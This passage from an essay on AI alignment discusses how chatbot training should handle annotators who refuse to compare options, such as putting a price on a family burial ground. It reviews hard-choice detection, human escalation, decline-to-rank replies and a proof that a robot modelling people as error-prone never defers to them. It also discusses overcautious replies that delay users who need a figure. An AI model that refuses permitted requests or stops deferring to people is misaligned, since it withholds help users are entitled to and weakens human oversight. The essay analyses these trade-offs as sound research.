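Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting systems. A chatbot could sample one at random, in which case 64 users in 100 would get a price for the burial ground, and chance alone would decide which ones. It could present several views together, but that would display the price, which is what the refusers object to. Or it could match the system to a preference the user has declared, which seems the best option here if the user has declared one.

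Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests detecting hard choices with several rewards that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. The system has a preference only if all the rewards agree. Suppose reply A is 4 points better than reply B on usefulness and 5 points worse on respect. Rewards that put weights of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on usefulness, and the rest on respect, give A margins of −0.50, −0.05 and +0.40, so the choice is hard. The rewards still disagree if A becomes 0.2 points more useful, as they should when two options are on a par.

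Someone has to set the range of weights, which determines how often the system classifies a choice as hard. Conflicting weights also describe a torn annotator better than one who objects to the weighing. Once it has identified a hard choice, the system still needs a rule for what to do.

### Leaving prompts out or handing them over

A developer can exclude a prompt from reward optimisation when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3. This removes the biased margin for the burial ground prompt, but training on other prompts, such as those about pricing used cars, can still influence how the model responds to it. The developer can limit this influence by keeping the excluded prompts in training with the reward set to zero, so that the penalty for drifting still applies to them.

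Exclusion makes more sense for general benchmarks, where Zhang and colleagues recommend it. They used a reward model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, by how much people were likely to disagree about the responses. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and the language model preferred compliance every time. A developer who removes such prompts from the main score should report them separately so that readers can see how the chatbot handles them.

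The developer can instead send prompts above the threshold to people, or apply a written rule that people have agreed on. For the burial ground, the rule might require the chatbot not to volunteer a price, to ask what the user needs, and to explain how to get a valuation if the user wants one.

Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should recognise hard choices, where the options are on a par, and bring people in to make them. Chang thinks it is always permissible, as far as the options themselves go, to flip a coin when they are incomparable or the facts are uncertain, but never in a hard choice. So a system that treats parity as uncertainty will wrongly treat a random pick as permissible in hard choices.

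Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which Chang's team is building toy versions of the model. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag two candidates as on a par, and the hiring committee would decide which values matter most. The committee's answer would settle that case and change how the algorithm treats later ones.

This suits a hiring committee, which has the authority to commit its employer, but it is less clear who should commit on behalf of a chatbot's users. A family could decide that respect for its ancestors outweighs the money, but that is quite different from a developer deciding it for everyone. An annotator who thinks the land should never be weighed against money would also reject an invitation to weigh them.

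Wang agrees with Chang that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but criticises Chang for not engaging with specific technologies or explaining what goes wrong if a machine misses a hard choice. Wang also points out that human review can defeat the purpose of automation. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous.

Written rules are faster, but they also need a justification. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to justify or legitimise outputs on which people reasonably disagree, according to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, the MINT research group's summary of their article. If they are right, a rule about burial grounds is still open to dispute. People can at least read the rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a reward margin.

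### Adding replies that decline to rank the goods

The refusals may be due to this particular pair of replies. Reply A names a price, and reply B declines without offering other help. A reply D could say that many families would not put a price on such a place, mention possible legal limits on selling it, and ask whether the user needs a valuation for a particular purpose. Some annotators who refused to compare A with B might be willing to rank D above A.

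Suppose 70% of annotators prefer D to A, 60% prefer D to B, and nobody refuses. If the starting model writes all three equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained chatbot writes D 98% of the time. But if the starting model writes D only once in 1,000 replies and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the trained chatbot writes D about 10% of the time and B most of the rest of the time. The developer therefore needs to teach the model to write replies like D, for instance with demonstrations, before asking annotators to compare them.

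Automated judges may undo this work by marking down replies that ask for clarification. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score replies to ambiguous requests, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. In the divisive part of WildBench, a chatbot that asked for clarification lost in five cases out of six. Reply D will probably score better if it offers something useful before asking its question.

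This option does the most to give refusers something they can endorse, and it works well with a written rule for when to use such replies. It still needs evidence, from a panel that includes refusers, that they do endorse it.

### The argument against forced comparisons

So far, the developer has collected comparisons and then corrected how it uses them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that the problem starts during collection, because alignment data usually come from people who had to choose between the options.

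In their model, a person judges options by two utilities, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, such as usefulness and respect. If A is better on one and B on the other, the person finds them incomparable. When forced to choose, the person combines the utilities as $w\nu_1 + (1-w)\nu_2$, with a weight $w$ that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose A is 1 point better on usefulness and 1 point worse on respect. The person picks A whenever $w$ exceeds 0.5, which happens roughly two times in three if $w$ averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

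A learner that assumes a single utility treats someone who keeps changing their mind as prone to error. Benavoli and colleagues, who conclude that current alignment is "flawed from the start", connect this to a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person. They prove that if the person seems error-prone and the robot is certain about what the person wants, deferring is never the robot's best option. Letting people report incomparability removes this problem for a rational person, since deferring is then never clearly worse than the alternatives.

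The lemma shows only that forced answers can make a reasonable person look unreliable, and that a learner ignoring this may be overconfident in its estimate. The result about deferring concerns a robot with no uncertainty, and a developer can give the robot uncertainty without changing the data. Forced answers also contain some information about conflict, because in this model people reverse themselves only when the utilities disagree. Most datasets can't reveal these reversals, though, because each person answers each question only once. The argument is a good reason to offer an opt-out, but it doesn't count against forcing a choice on a few randomly chosen comparisons.

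### Ranking replies and ranking goods

A developer might object that the chatbot still has to choose a response when asked about the burial ground, since even a refusal or a blank screen is a response. Training makes some responses more likely than others, so it ranks them even if the annotators would not.

Caution also has drawbacks. An executor may need a figure for a tax return, and a family whose land the government is taking may need one to claim compensation. Reply D would delay them, and a lecture about ancestors would be insulting. The preferences of the judges that favored compliance may partly reflect what such users want.

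Errors in predicting refusals make these problems worse. Suppose 1% of prompts would provoke refusals on principle, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged prompts would be ones people object to, and the other 85% would get a cautious reply unnecessarily. The threshold for a cautious reply should therefore be high, and the system should drop the caution as soon as the user explains why they need a number.

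The objection is right that the chatbot must rank responses, but ranking responses isn't the same as ranking the goods they discuss. Someone who hasn't compared the land with any sum of money can still think "I wouldn't put a price on it" is a better reply than a figure. A developer can therefore train the chatbot to prefer reply D while leaving the value of the land open.

This answer stops working when every available reply takes a side. If a court orders a valuation and the only question is which figure to give, choosing between replies means choosing between prices. The answer is also weaker across many conversations. If a chatbot names a price when refusing would cost the user a fortune, but refuses when it would cost them a few pounds, its choices imply that it treats refusing as worth more than a few pounds and less than a fortune.

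It fails most clearly when the system acts instead of advising. Wang takes self-driving cars and organ allocation as the main cases because there the system itself makes the decision. Suppose an AI agent manages the family's property and has until midnight to answer an offer for the burial ground. The family loses the land if the agent accepts and the money if it doesn't, however tactfully the agent describes what it did. The developer should have the agent ask the family, and should agree with them beforehand on what it will do if nobody answers.
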